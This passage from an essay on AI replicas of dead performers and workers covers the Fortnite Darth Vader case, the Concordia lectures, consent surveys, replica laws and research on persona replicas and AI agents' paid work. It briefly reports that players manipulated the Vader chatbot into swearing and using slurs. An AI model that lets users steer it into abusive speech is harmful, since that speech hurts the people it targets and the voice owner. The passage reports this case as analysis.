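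Players could talk to this Vader, and a language model made up his answers, so Jones supplied only the voice. Some players soon tricked the character into swearing and using slurs, and Epic had to rush out a fix, according to PC Gamer's *SAG-AFTRA files unfair labor practice complaint against Epic*. News of Jones's agreement came out two months before ChatGPT, so he may have been thinking of new scripted films rather than a Vader who would improvise with strangers. His family still supported the project and saw it as a way to honor his legacy.

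On May 19, 2025, SAG-AFTRA, a union representing about 160,000 actors and other media workers, filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that handles such disputes. *Charge Against Employer* (2025) accuses Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary, of using AI-generated voices "to replace bargaining unit work" (work done by the group of workers the union represents) without giving the union notice or a chance to bargain. When workers have a union, US law generally requires the employer to bargain before changing their pay or working conditions.

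SAG-AFTRA didn't dispute Jones's consent in its charge, and in a public statement it celebrated the right of its members "and their estates" to control their digital replicas. The union was defending other members, including those who had previously matched Vader's rhythm and tone in video games.

Studios hired these actors to sound like Jones because he couldn't record every line for every game. A replica removes that limit, so Jones's consent was enough to put their jobs at risk, although none of them had agreed to anything. Hanson's contract lawyer puts other lawyers' jobs at risk in the same way when she agrees to be copied. The sound-alikes are worse off than those lawyers in one respect, because Disney owns Vader and they can't take their version of him to a rival studio.

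Epic could have argued in its defense that the replica was doing a new kind of job, since no actor could hold live conversations with every *Fortnite* player at once. The union could have answered that Vader needs a voice in any game, and that Epic could have paid an actor to record some lines. Epic might also have left Vader silent, so how much work the actors lost depends on what the company would have done without the replica.

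Nobody seems to have ruled on this. The NLRB's *Recent Charges and Petitions Filings* lists the case as closed and gives no reason. The only account of how it ended comes from a gaming site, Gaming Amigos, whose *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* (2025) cites posts on X from July 31, 2025, saying that the union had withdrawn the charge. Neither side had confirmed it. A withdrawal would make sense, because three weeks earlier SAG-AFTRA's members had approved a new video-game contract after a strike that began in July 2024. AI replicas were the central legal issue in that strike, according to Esports Legal News' *SAG-AFTRA Win Against AI in Gaming* (2025).

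The new contract requires companies that use AI to disclose it and get performers' consent. It also lets performers suspend their consent to new AI-generated material during a strike. A dead performer can't do that, and an heir who is collecting license fees may not want to. Unless a contract gives someone else the power to stop it, a company could keep using a dead actor's replica while living actors are on strike.

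In April 2026, Epic released Conversations, a feature that builds on the Vader technology. Carcasole reports that it lets people who design their own *Fortnite* worlds add characters that talk with players. These characters don't need to sound like anyone who ever lived. If they replace voice actors, there is no estate to ask for permission, but the union has the same complaint.

### Gagnon's lectures at Concordia

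François-Marc Gagnon, an art historian, recorded video lectures for an online course on Canadian art at Concordia University in Montreal. He died on March 28, 2019, and the university was still using the lectures in January 2021. Gagnon wrote and delivered every word himself, and no software added anything.

The Concordian's *An eConcordia class is continuing to use online course content* describes how a student, Aaron Ansuini, learned that Gagnon was dead. While looking for Gagnon's email address to ask about an art collector mentioned in a lecture, he found an "In Memoriam" page. The course outline named Marco Deyasi, a living art historian, as the instructor and Gagnon as the lecturer, and Ansuini had assumed that both were alive and teaching the course together. The only email he had received about the course was unsigned, and he thought Gagnon had sent it.

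His post about the discovery drew more than 23,000 retweets. The university first said there should have been no confusion about who was teaching, according to CKPG Today's *Concordia University says lectures from dead professor were ‘teaching tool’* (2021). It then changed the information it gave to students, as radio station CJME reported, and the department added a biography that mentioned the professor's death. By February 2 the university had apologized for its handling of the course, according to Times Higher Education's *Dead professor’s course alerts faculty to Covid-era rights* (2021).

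Concordia defended the use of the lectures themselves. A spokesperson said that Gagnon had developed the course some time before he died, that such courses were made to last, and that his lectures were a teaching tool like a textbook. The head of his department called them a gift and his legacy. Ansuini objected that comparing a teacher to a textbook belittled the relationship between teachers and students.

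The textbook comparison is a good answer to the complaint that Gagnon was working without permission. He recorded the lectures for students to watch later, and nobody thinks a university must stop assigning a book when its author dies. But students know a textbook can't reply to them, whereas Ansuini chose to write to Gagnon thinking he was alive. A note in the course outline saying that Gagnon had died would have prevented the misunderstanding.

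The comparison with a textbook helps the university less on the question of money. A textbook's author usually earns royalties, which go to the author's heirs after death. The Concordian doesn't mention any payment to Gagnon or his family, so it is unclear whether he sold the lectures for a fee, made them as part of his job, or had a continuing share. The university presumably paid Deyasi, who described his role as giving students individual feedback on their written work. So it still needed a living teacher for marking, but didn't need to hire one to lecture.

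That division of labor worried teachers' unions. Many universities had just moved their courses online because of the pandemic, and Times Higher Education reports that the unions saw the case as a warning about encroachments on intellectual property. A lecturer who records a course and signs away the rights may make it easier for the university to replace her with the recording the next year, even if she is still alive.

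If Concordia had trained a chatbot on the lectures, the chatbot might have answered Ansuini's question about the collector, or it might have made up an answer and given it in Gagnon's name. The recordings couldn't invent answers, so Gagnon had less reason to object to them than Jones had to object to an improvising Vader. A university that wants to imitate a lecturer instead of replaying recordings would need new permission, and after the lecturer's death it can only ask the heirs.

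### What an heir gains and a union defends

Heirs are the obvious people to speak for the dead, but their financial interests can be quite different from the dead person's. Suppose a game studio needs 100 recording sessions and sound-alikes charge $1,000 per session. A dead star's estate offers a replica for $40,000 instead. If the studio accepts, it saves $60,000, the estate gains $40,000, and the sound-alikes lose $100,000.

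A living star who did the job personally would need 100 days, and might refuse because the script was bad or to spend the summer at home. The heir only has to sign a contract, and can sign another the next day for a different game. If the fees are good, the heir's main financial reason to refuse is that too many appearances might make the voice less valuable.

An estate with an enforceable right is also the only seller of the real name and voice, so it can charge more than the software costs to run, unlike the builders of free Zhang personas. The alternatives still limit its price. In the example, no studio would pay the estate more than $100,000 unless players cared that the voice was really based on the star's.

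Many heirs care about what the dead person would have wanted, and some will turn down money, but leaving instructions is safer. The comedian Robin Williams, who died in 2014, left a trust that restricts commercial use of his likeness until 2039. Whatever Inc., a production company that had digitally revived a dead person, proposed rules for such cases in Immerse's *Guidelines for ethical virtual resurrection of the “working dead”*. It coined the acronym D.E.A.D., for "Digital Employment After Death."

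A union can bargain for things that a single heir can't get, such as notice before a studio replaces anyone. But its living members elect its leaders and pay its dues. Actors who imitate Jones's voice could tell SAG-AFTRA that they had lost work, but Jones had died and couldn't object to the slurs. The union accordingly filed its charge over lost work and made no demand about what Vader could be made to say.

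Sometimes the union also has to decide for a dead performer. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract with the film and television studios, which was due for renegotiation in 2026, treated a performer's consent as valid after death unless the performer had limited it. If a studio needed new consent, it had to ask the dead performer's representative, or the union if it couldn't find one. The union would then decide whether a dead member should take a role that a living member might want. It could refuse a part the dead actor would have loved, with nobody to object on the actor's behalf.

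### Public opinion on consent

The legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki ran an experiment in August 2023 to measure how much a dead person's wishes matter to other people. He recruited 222 American adults through an online panel and had them read about Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her friends are considering a company's service that would recreate her appearance and way of thinking from the texts, recordings and images she left.

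Participants first rated how socially acceptable it would be to recreate Catherine, on a five-point scale, without knowing her wishes. They then rated it again, assuming her parents had agreed. Finally, Iwasaki told a randomly chosen half that Catherine had agreed while she was alive and the other half that she had refused, and asked for a third rating.

| What participants knew | Acceptable | Neutral | Unacceptable |
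|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Catherine's wishes | 11.3% | 12.2% | 76.6% |
| Her parents agreed | 27.0% | 16.2% | 56.8% |
| Catherine had agreed | 57.9% | 16.7% | 25.4% |
| Catherine had refused | 2.8% | 8.3% | 88.9% |

Of the roughly 108 people who learned that Catherine had refused, only three found the service acceptable. The two groups' average ratings differed by about two points on the five-point scale, which is very large for one sentence of new information. Her parents' agreement had a much weaker effect than her own, and most people still disapproved when only the parents had agreed. Even when Catherine herself had consented, a quarter found the service unacceptable.

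The random assignment makes the comparison between consent and refusal fairly reliable. The figure for the parents is weaker evidence, because the same people answered that question right after the first one and may have felt they were supposed to change their rating. Iwasaki also couldn't afford a control group that received no new information. Catherine's friends wanted comfort and weren't going to put her to work or sell her. People might judge an employer more harshly, or might care less if the company wanted only an engineer's technical judgment.

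Iwasaki also asked participants to imagine being Catherine. About 59% said they would refuse to let their friends recreate them, and 28% said they would agree. From this he tentatively concludes that the law should adopt an opt-in rule, which would forbid reconstruction unless the person consented in life. An opt-out rule would allow it unless the person had objected.

His argument depends on the people who never state a preference. Let b be what a person would gain from being reconstructed, which is negative if they dislike the idea, and let e be the effort of putting their wishes on record. Under an opt-in rule, people consent only if b is greater than e. Under an opt-out rule, they object only if b is less than −e. Anyone in between stays silent under both rules, so the default determines whether they count as consenting.

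For example, if a lawyer charges $200 to add a clause to a will, someone who would pay only $50 to avoid being reconstructed won't add one. This person is protected only if the rule is opt-in. An opt-in rule also leaves out people who would like to be reconstructed but not enough to pay the lawyer. But if most people dislike the idea, an opt-in rule goes against fewer people's wishes than an opt-out rule, and fewer people have to pay for a clause.

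The model includes the benefit to relatives, but Iwasaki assumes that relatives who respect the person's wishes will mostly want what the person wants. He adds that if they want it much more than the person does, they can pay the person to agree. That seems reasonable for a grieving family but much less convincing for a star's estate, which may earn millions from a use the star would have hated and can't pay him once he is dead.

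### What the replica laws cover

In the United States, the law on replicas of the dead varies by state, and the best-known statutes were written with performers in mind. California's AB 1836, in force since January 2025, requires consent to use a digital replica of a dead personality in a sound recording or in a film, show, game or similar expressive work. A violator owes at least $10,000. New York has had a law on dead performers since 2021. Its first version let producers avoid liability for a replica by displaying a prominent disclaimer, but in December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a stricter version that requires consent from heirs or executors.

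| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Whose replica | People whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died, or because they died | People who made a living by acting, singing, dancing or playing music and lived in New York when they died |
| Protection after death | 70 years | 40 years |

Both states also have broader rules against using a commercially valuable name or face to sell goods or advertise without permission. Both make exceptions for uses such as news, criticism, satire and parody. California also allows a documentary or biographical work to portray the dead person as themselves, unless it gives the false impression that the replica is authentic.

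Under California law, a digital replica must be a highly realistic version of someone's voice or appearance in a performance they didn't give, or in a real performance that someone has fundamentally altered. Gagnon's lectures wouldn't count because he gave them, but a new lecture by a realistic avatar of him might.

Unlike the rule Iwasaki favors, these laws mostly require the heirs' permission. If the dead person left no instructions, the heirs can agree to a replica the person never considered. In California, the rights can also pass to someone outside the family by contract or will, so the "heir" may be a company that bought them as an investment. If the person left the rights to nobody and has no surviving spouse, children, grandchildren or parents, the rights end and anyone can use the replica. China's Civil Code also depends on close relatives to act, as Zhang's case shows.

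Since 2025, California and New York have also refused to enforce certain contracts that let a company replace a living performer's work with a replica, if the contract doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably clearly and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union. This helps an actor who might otherwise sign a broad release early in a career and be bound by it after death, but it doesn't stop an heir from later selling broad rights on purpose.

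The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill reintroduced in April 2025, would give everyone, famous or not, a national right over realistic replicas of their voice and appearance. The right would last ten years after death, and heirs could extend it to as many as 70 if they kept making authorized public use of the replica. This condition gives heirs a reason to keep using the replica, since a family that refused every offer would lose the right after ten years. Until Congress passes such a law, protection will depend on state law.

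### Whether an accountant or engineer would be covered

Suppose an accounting firm builds a skill package from the files of an accountant who has died, and uses it to check tax returns. California's replica rule would almost certainly not apply, because her name and voice probably had no commercial value, although her work did, and the package uses neither her voice nor her face. New York's replica rule would not cover her either, because she wasn't a performer. NO FAKES would protect her if the firm gave the package a realistic version of her voice, but the firm could avoid the law by having the package reply in text.

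An engineer famous enough to sell products might have more protection. If a software company advertised its design tool under the engineer's name, the estate could probably sue under the older rules about advertising. The company could then remove the name and keep the method. Anonymity doesn't make work such as checking a tax return any worse, whereas removing Jones's voice would have ruined the product because *Fortnite* players wanted to hear it.

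The accountant's family might have a better claim under her employment contract, or under copyright if she, rather than the firm, owned something she wrote, but they would have to know that the package existed.

Her living colleagues may be better placed to object. In the *Fortnite* case, SAG-AFTRA claimed that Epic had replaced union members' work without bargaining. That claim didn't depend on whose voice Epic used or whether anyone famous had died, so a union of accountants could make it about a package with no name on it. Few accountants could use this argument, since only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. Unionized accountants would be bargaining over their own jobs, and their union might accept severance pay and let the firm keep the package.

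## Experiments on whether a reconstruction keeps a person's abilities

A union that bargains over a dead accountant's skill package assumes that the package can do at least part of her job. Experiments could test this, but researchers have mostly tested whether a language model can guess a living person's answers to a questionnaire, which is easier. The rest of the evidence comes from exams, chess and writing, and is fairly encouraging about reproducing a person's style but much less so about reproducing their judgment.

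### What an employer pays for

An engineer's salary buys several abilities at once, and they leave very different traces.

| Ability | What traces record | What they usually leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Facts and procedures she wrote down | Things she only remembered |
| Judgment on new cases | Past decisions, sometimes with reasons | Options she dropped without comment |
| Style | Almost every sentence she wrote | Very little, if she wrote a lot |
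| Motivation | Hours, deadlines, complaints | Why she kept going |
| Contacts | Names and old conversations | Other people's trust in her |
| Learning on the job | What she knew at each date | How she would handle next year's surprise |

Some of these gaps matter less than others. Software doesn't need motivation to start work, but a person who cares about the result may also check a dull file twice or refuse to sign a bad design. Contacts are mostly lost, because a supplier who warned the engineer about shortages did so as a favor to her. A saved template doesn't learn unless someone updates it, so its knowledge becomes outdated, as happened with the Zhang Xuefeng personas.

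Her judgment is harder to find in an archive than her style. Her files may show that she chose steel 40 times, but not how often she considered aluminum and rejected it before writing anything down.

### How normalized accuracy works

People often contradict themselves when they answer the same question twice, so nobody should expect a replica to match them perfectly. Researchers therefore compare the replica with the person's own consistency:

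normalized accuracy = (replica's agreement with the person) / (person's agreement with their own earlier answers)

A value of 1 means that the replica predicts someone's answers as well as that person's earlier answers do.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025), one of the main datasets for such tests, contains survey answers from 2,058 people in the United States. Each person answered 500 questions over four rounds, which took almost two and a half hours on average. A language model then used part of each person's record to predict the rest. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) gives its average accuracy as 71.7%, about 87.7% of people's own consistency, which implies that people scored about 82% against their own earlier answers. The measure gives partial credit, so on a scale from 1 to 7, a prediction of 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 83%.

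A program that knows nothing about a person still scores above zero, because most people give fairly ordinary answers to most questions. The replica's score of 88% therefore doesn't mean that it has captured 88% of the person.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) did the most to start this research. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on subjects from childhood to politics. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and repeated it two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model each person's interview and told it to answer the survey as that person. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

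| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Divided by people's own 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) cites earlier figures from the same project of 86% for the combined version and 74% for demographics alone.

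The interviews clearly helped. But a program that gives everybody the same answers already scores 75% on the normalized measure, so replicas should be judged on the range between 59.3% and 79.5% in raw accuracy. The best replica covers about two-thirds of that range, which is a fairer description of its success than its normalized score of 92%. It also doesn't seem to need much material. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

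The participants also played games for real money, in which they could share it, trust another player or keep what they had. The interviews didn't help predict their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combined replica missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for demographics alone and 0.28 for predicting the average choice every time. When people repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The replicas favored whatever earned the most money more than people did. An interview records how people describe themselves, which may be a poor guide to how they act when something is at stake, and employers care mostly about how people act.

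### How a replica can score well by guessing the average

Suppose an engineer rates four designs from 1 to 7. She gives them 5, 4, 6 and 2, while her colleagues' average ratings are 5, 4, 5 and 5. A program that always gives the colleagues' average rating would be 100%, 100%, 83% and 50% accurate on the four designs, or 83% overall. If her own ratings agree 85% of the time when she repeats them, the program's normalized accuracy is 83% divided by 85%, or 98%. But the program approves the fourth design, which she thought was bad and her colleagues thought was fine. An employer who wanted her back would want her for judgments like this one, where she disagrees with her colleagues.

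Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found that replicas given a person's full record were only slightly more accurate than the host model with no information about the person. They invited the *Twin-2K-500* participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Replicas with the full record were 74.8% accurate. Replicas with only 14 demographic facts reached 74.6%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The host model alone reached 73.4%, and random answers 62.9%. The host model alone therefore accounts for 10.5 of the 11.9 points by which the full replicas beat random guessing.

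The full record helped somewhat to predict who would score higher than whom. The correlation between replicas' and people's answers was 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographics alone. Peng and colleagues note that 0.20 is about the correlation between height and intelligence. The replicas' answers were also closer to those of the uninformed host model than to those of the people they were imitating. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't fix this.

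One possible excuse for the replicas is that people are erratic, and no method could predict what makes their answers unusual. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested this by splitting each answer into parts:

answer = average answer to that question + person's deviation

deviation = stable part + noise

The stable part of a person's deviations is what persists when they answer the same question again. In the *Twin-2K-500* data, it made up 61.2% of the variation in deviations. Very little of it came from a general habit of answering high or low. Most was specific to particular questions. For example, someone may like jazz more than other people do and cilantro less. The replicas recovered only about a tenth of this question-specific part, whereas people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

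Ahn and colleagues also tested the crude program from the engineering example on real data, predicting each answer from the average of the other participants' answers. It beat the language model by 1.1 to 2.9 points in all four datasets they examined.

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on selected examples, made the replicas more realistic as a group but less accurate as copies of individuals. In the mega-study data, the replicas' answers to a typical question varied 63% as much as people's answers before fine-tuning and 93% as much afterward. But the fine-tuned model recovered less than half as much of the question-specific part as before.

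In a more hopeful result from the same study, the replicas recovered about a quarter of the question-specific part on ten questions about support for government policies, compared with less than 1% on 29 other questions. The personas may have contained more information relevant to policy. If so, an engineer's old design reviews might predict her next review much better than a personality test predicts her taste in food.

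Kinzinger and Hartmann's results are also somewhat encouraging. They built replicas of 500 people from a German household survey that wasn't designed for this purpose. On 183 withheld questions, their best version was 78.8% accurate, and their highest correlation was 0.59, three times the figure in the mega-study. Some of the withheld questions were probably close to ones the models had seen, since the survey covers subjects such as jobs, families and household equipment in detail. But many new tasks at work resemble old ones, so an employer with a large archive would often have the same advantage.

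Dead people mostly leave behind messages and posts rather than completed surveys. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them take a personality test as each person. The models also took the test without the posts, as a control. On openness to experience, the posts reduced GPT-4's average error from 0.58 to 0.50 on a five-point scale, which was still higher than the 0.47 that two smaller models got without the posts.

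The averages also hid large differences between people. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of the users but 1.1 for the least open quarter. Most of these users were quite open, so a model that rates everyone as open will usually be nearly right. This is a bad sign for anyone who wants to copy exceptional workers, because the replicas do worst with people who are far from average.

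The test is weak evidence of what a large archive could make possible, because the models were old and the average user had written only 867 words, while Igor Kiriluk left thousands of pages. Giving the models more of a user's text didn't reliably reduce the error, but nobody in the sample had nearly as much text as he did.

### Why an expert persona doesn't make an expert

A replica could be wrong about an engineer's political opinions and still design a good bridge. To study ability at work, researchers have tested whether a model does expert tasks better when the prompt tells it to be an expert.

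Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that a model can do worse with an expert persona than without one. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. In another test, a model had to find the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36, since only a pair of ones totals less than 3. With a mathematician persona, it wrongly counted nine such outcomes.

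The personas did help with tone, format and some kinds of writing. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona shifts the model toward following instructions, which improves its style but interferes with recalling facts.

Other researchers have found less damage. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. For every model and type of expert persona, the persona helped or made no significant difference on at least 78% of the tasks. But irrelevant details, such as telling a model its name or favorite color, sometimes lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points.

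A reconstruction of a dead person contains many irrelevant details. Kiriluk's persona includes his itching legs and his blood sugar, which could conceivably make the program a little worse at statistics. The effect may be small in practice, because the models tested were much weaker than the ones Kiriluk's builder uses. Instructions to ignore irrelevant details worked only on the largest of the tested models.

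A persona can also make the same model sound more expert. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to 1,140 questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance. Another AI model graded the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them. The average grade was 4.39 with no role and 4.38 with the best method of assigning one. Roles raised the grade for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55, and accuracy hardly changed. The answers also got longer, with more caveats and specialist terms, so some of the added depth may have been jargon.

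Roles did slightly better on requests for advice and worse on requests for an explanation. This might partly explain the appeal of an adviser like the Zhang persona, though a higher grade for advice doesn't mean anyone who followed it was better off.

In *Prompting Science Report 4*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) found that giving a language model an expert persona doesn't reliably improve its accuracy on hard academic questions, while personas such as a layperson or a toddler often reduce it. In *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that when language models first came out, people assumed personas would really help, but that "it matters less today."

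The host model learned its statistics and programming from an enormous amount of text during training, and that knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A persona in the prompt doesn't change the weights. It can influence which abilities the model uses and how it presents the result, but the sentence "you are a brilliant structural engineer" adds no knowledge of engineering. Fine-tuning does change the weights, but one person's emails contain far less engineering than the model's original training text.

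A reconstruction therefore has the host's skill whether or not the dead person had it. In the mega-study, some questions had correct answers, and the replicas tended to answer these correctly even when the people they were imitating didn't.

Private information is the main exception. These experiments used general roles and mostly public knowledge, so they don't show what happens when a persona contains information the host model lacks. The code reviewer's warning about the old billing system would help any host model that received it, but it would help just as much in a file without her name on it. The benefit would therefore be evidence of what she knew, not that the program had become like her.

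### Chess copies with borrowed strength

In chess, researchers can measure strength and style separately, and some players have thousands of recorded games. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) describes models tuned to individual players, which predicted those players' moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than models of players at the same level. The researchers could almost always identify which of 400 players had played a given sample of games, but the approach did not extend to the strongest players.

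According to *Matilda* (2026), the tuning needed at least 5,000 chess games per player and didn't work with about 1,000, though a newer method needs only about 20. Even so, *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) describes modeling particular past champions as an open challenge.

In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) tried to copy eight elite chess players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. Hanna trained the models on each player's games against opponents outside the group, withholding all 1,609 games that the eight had played against one another. The models then played those matchups thousands of times.

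One of Hanna's two main methods reproduced the players' choice of openings well enough to identify the players. Of the 40,320 ways to match eight models to eight players, the correct one fit the hidden games best. But the method did little to reproduce how often each player won, lost or drew. The other method reproduced these results better, though it was worse on openings.

Hanna also used Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human, to steer every copy away from poor moves, because the base model had learned partly from games by players of all levels. Some of the Carlsen copy's strength therefore came from the engine, though it got its taste in openings from Carlsen.

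### Why an author's style survives

The best evidence that a model can reproduce a professional skill comes from literary writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate writing programs to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each passage, a writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of the content to write. The writers had no time limit and earned $75 for up to 450 words. Three AI models got the same instructions.

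Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written one and, in a separate task, the one closer in style to a real passage by the author. The expert readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people. When the AI had only the instructions, the experts preferred the human passages by a factor of six to eight. General readers had no clear preference on style and thought the AI passages were better written.

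The researchers next fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 of the authors, leaving out the passages the writers had been asked to recreate. This reversed the experts' preference. The table gives the estimated chance that a reader would choose the fine-tuned model's passage over the human one.

| Readers | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 74% | 58% |
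| General readers | 80% | 70% |

The median cost of imitating an author was $81, including 100,000 words of output. The writers in the study would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, though the $81 doesn't cover the work of turning raw passages into a book. Imitations weren't better for authors with more published text. All 30 authors were alive, but the method uses only their books, so it should work equally well on dead authors.

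*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that after learning they had preferred the AI's writing, many writers began to value writing more for the process and intention behind it and less for the quality of the text.

This result goes against the idea that a persona changes only the surface of the writing. But the study compared the model's output with other people's imitations of Han Kang, not with new work by her. It shows that the model can sound more like an author than trained writers can for 450 words, but not that it can write as well as the author. The researchers also took the content from the author's own passage, so the study didn't test the ability to work out what should happen or whether the scene was worth writing.

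An author's style probably survives reconstruction because it is so thoroughly recorded. Every page contains hundreds of choices of word and rhythm, all visible in the finished text. But a novelist may choose a book's subject only ten times in a career, and may never write down the ideas they rejected. Style is also quicker to judge, since a reader can recognize it within a page, while a bad engineering decision may take years to show.

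This may also explain why fine-tuning helped here but made the survey replicas less faithful. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a separate model on each author's books, which gave it thousands of examples of the same person doing the same thing, whereas the survey researchers trained one model on many people's answers.

Philosophy is a harder case because a philosopher's answer depends on argument as well as style. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2024), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett and put ten new questions to both Dennett and the model. Participants tried to pick Dennett's answer from a set that included four from the model, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. According to *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023), 25 experts on his work succeeded 51% of the time, and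 people with no background in philosophy did little better than chance.

An old model could fool experts about half the time on questions Dennett hadn't answered before. But the participants were judging who had written an answer, so a weak argument in Dennett's style might pass. The experiment also needed Dennett to answer the questions himself. He died in April 2024, so anyone testing a reconstruction of him now has to use his existing work.

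### A test on the later part of a career

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that builds a replica from the first part of someone's career and compares its work with what the person did afterward. This test would matter most to an employer, and researchers could run it even for people who have died, because the later work already exists.

Suppose a company has ten years of work from each of 50 code reviewers. Researchers build a replica of each reviewer from the first seven years. They then give it the code changes that the reviewer examined in the last three, along with the information the reviewer had at the time. Experts who don't know where the comments came from decide which ones identify real faults, using records of what later broke.

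The same changes should also go to the bare host model, and to the host with a different reviewer's archive. The second comparison is important because anyone's archive would teach the model something about the company's systems. If S is the number of serious faults found, the reviewer's personal contribution is

S(host with her archive) − S(host with a colleague's archive)

Suppose the changes contained 40 serious faults and she caught 34 of them. The bare host finds 28, the host with a colleague's archive finds 32, and the host with her own archive finds 33. The company could truthfully say that her replica finds 97% as many faults as she did, but the bare host accounts for 28 of those 33, information about the company for four more, and information about her for only one.

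The replica could find as many faults as the reviewer but different ones, so researchers should look separately at the faults that she caught and the bare host missed. If the replica catches seven out of ten of these, it has probably learned a good deal of her judgment, but if it catches only one, it has learned very little, even if its comments sound like hers.

The host model must not have been trained on the answers. This would be a serious problem in tests of a novelist or a scientist, because the training data may include their later work. Hanna trained the chess model from scratch for this reason. A company's private records are safer to use, provided that nobody has trained the host on them.

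Starting with living reviewers would be sensible, because they can consent and can examine some old changes a second time. The second examination would show how consistent they are, which is impossible to measure directly in someone who has died. The researchers should also report results for each of the last three years separately. A replica that nearly matches the reviewer in the eighth year and falls far behind by the tenth may have kept her judgment but missed what she learned later.

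## Would an employer choose a dead worker over a general AI model?

A company that wants its dead code reviewer back could instead use the general AI model that her replica would run on. Hanson deliberately left this option out of his 1994 forecast. He supposed that building an intelligent system from scratch might be one of the hardest design tasks of all, and that engineers would learn to copy brains first. Human ability would then still be scarce, so a copied brain could earn money. He also briefly described the alternative, in which people with loyal human-level AIs would be like the owners of a hundred slaves as skilled as themselves, and would have little reason to work except for enjoyment.

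### How much paid work AI can do

General AI already does a good deal of work that clients pay for. The clearest measure is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects such as product animations, floor plans and data analysis. Each project includes the work a professional delivered for it. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

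In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

Some of the improvement up to July came from giving the agents professional software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized drafts as a demanding client would. The index leaves out work that involves dealing with clients, so it can't measure how much they care about who advises them.

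AI was still expensive for some of this work in July. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If a buyer spent all of that every time and couldn't predict which projects would succeed, each acceptable result would cost about $950, compared with an average human price of $633. With the same budget and November's success rate, each would cost about $363, plus the time someone spends checking the work. Checking matters because one model's attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom came from an image generator, while its actual 3D model was crude.

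The models do worse by the standards of a demanding employer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's research. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though Fable 5.2 averaged 82% when graded against it. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better human work.

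These are failures of judgment, and judgment is what an employer would most want from a dead researcher. Hanson expected emulations to do the jobs that AI does badly, but no emulations exist. A trace-based reconstruction runs on the same models that failed, so it would do better only if the person's traces supplied what the models lacked. The persona experiments give little reason to expect that in general.

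### Wages when the copied worker is nobody in particular

Hanson's argument about wages doesn't depend on whose mind a firm copies. The owner of a general model can run as many copies as the hardware allows. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on the best models, or billions on efficient open ones. The US labor force is about 170 million people.

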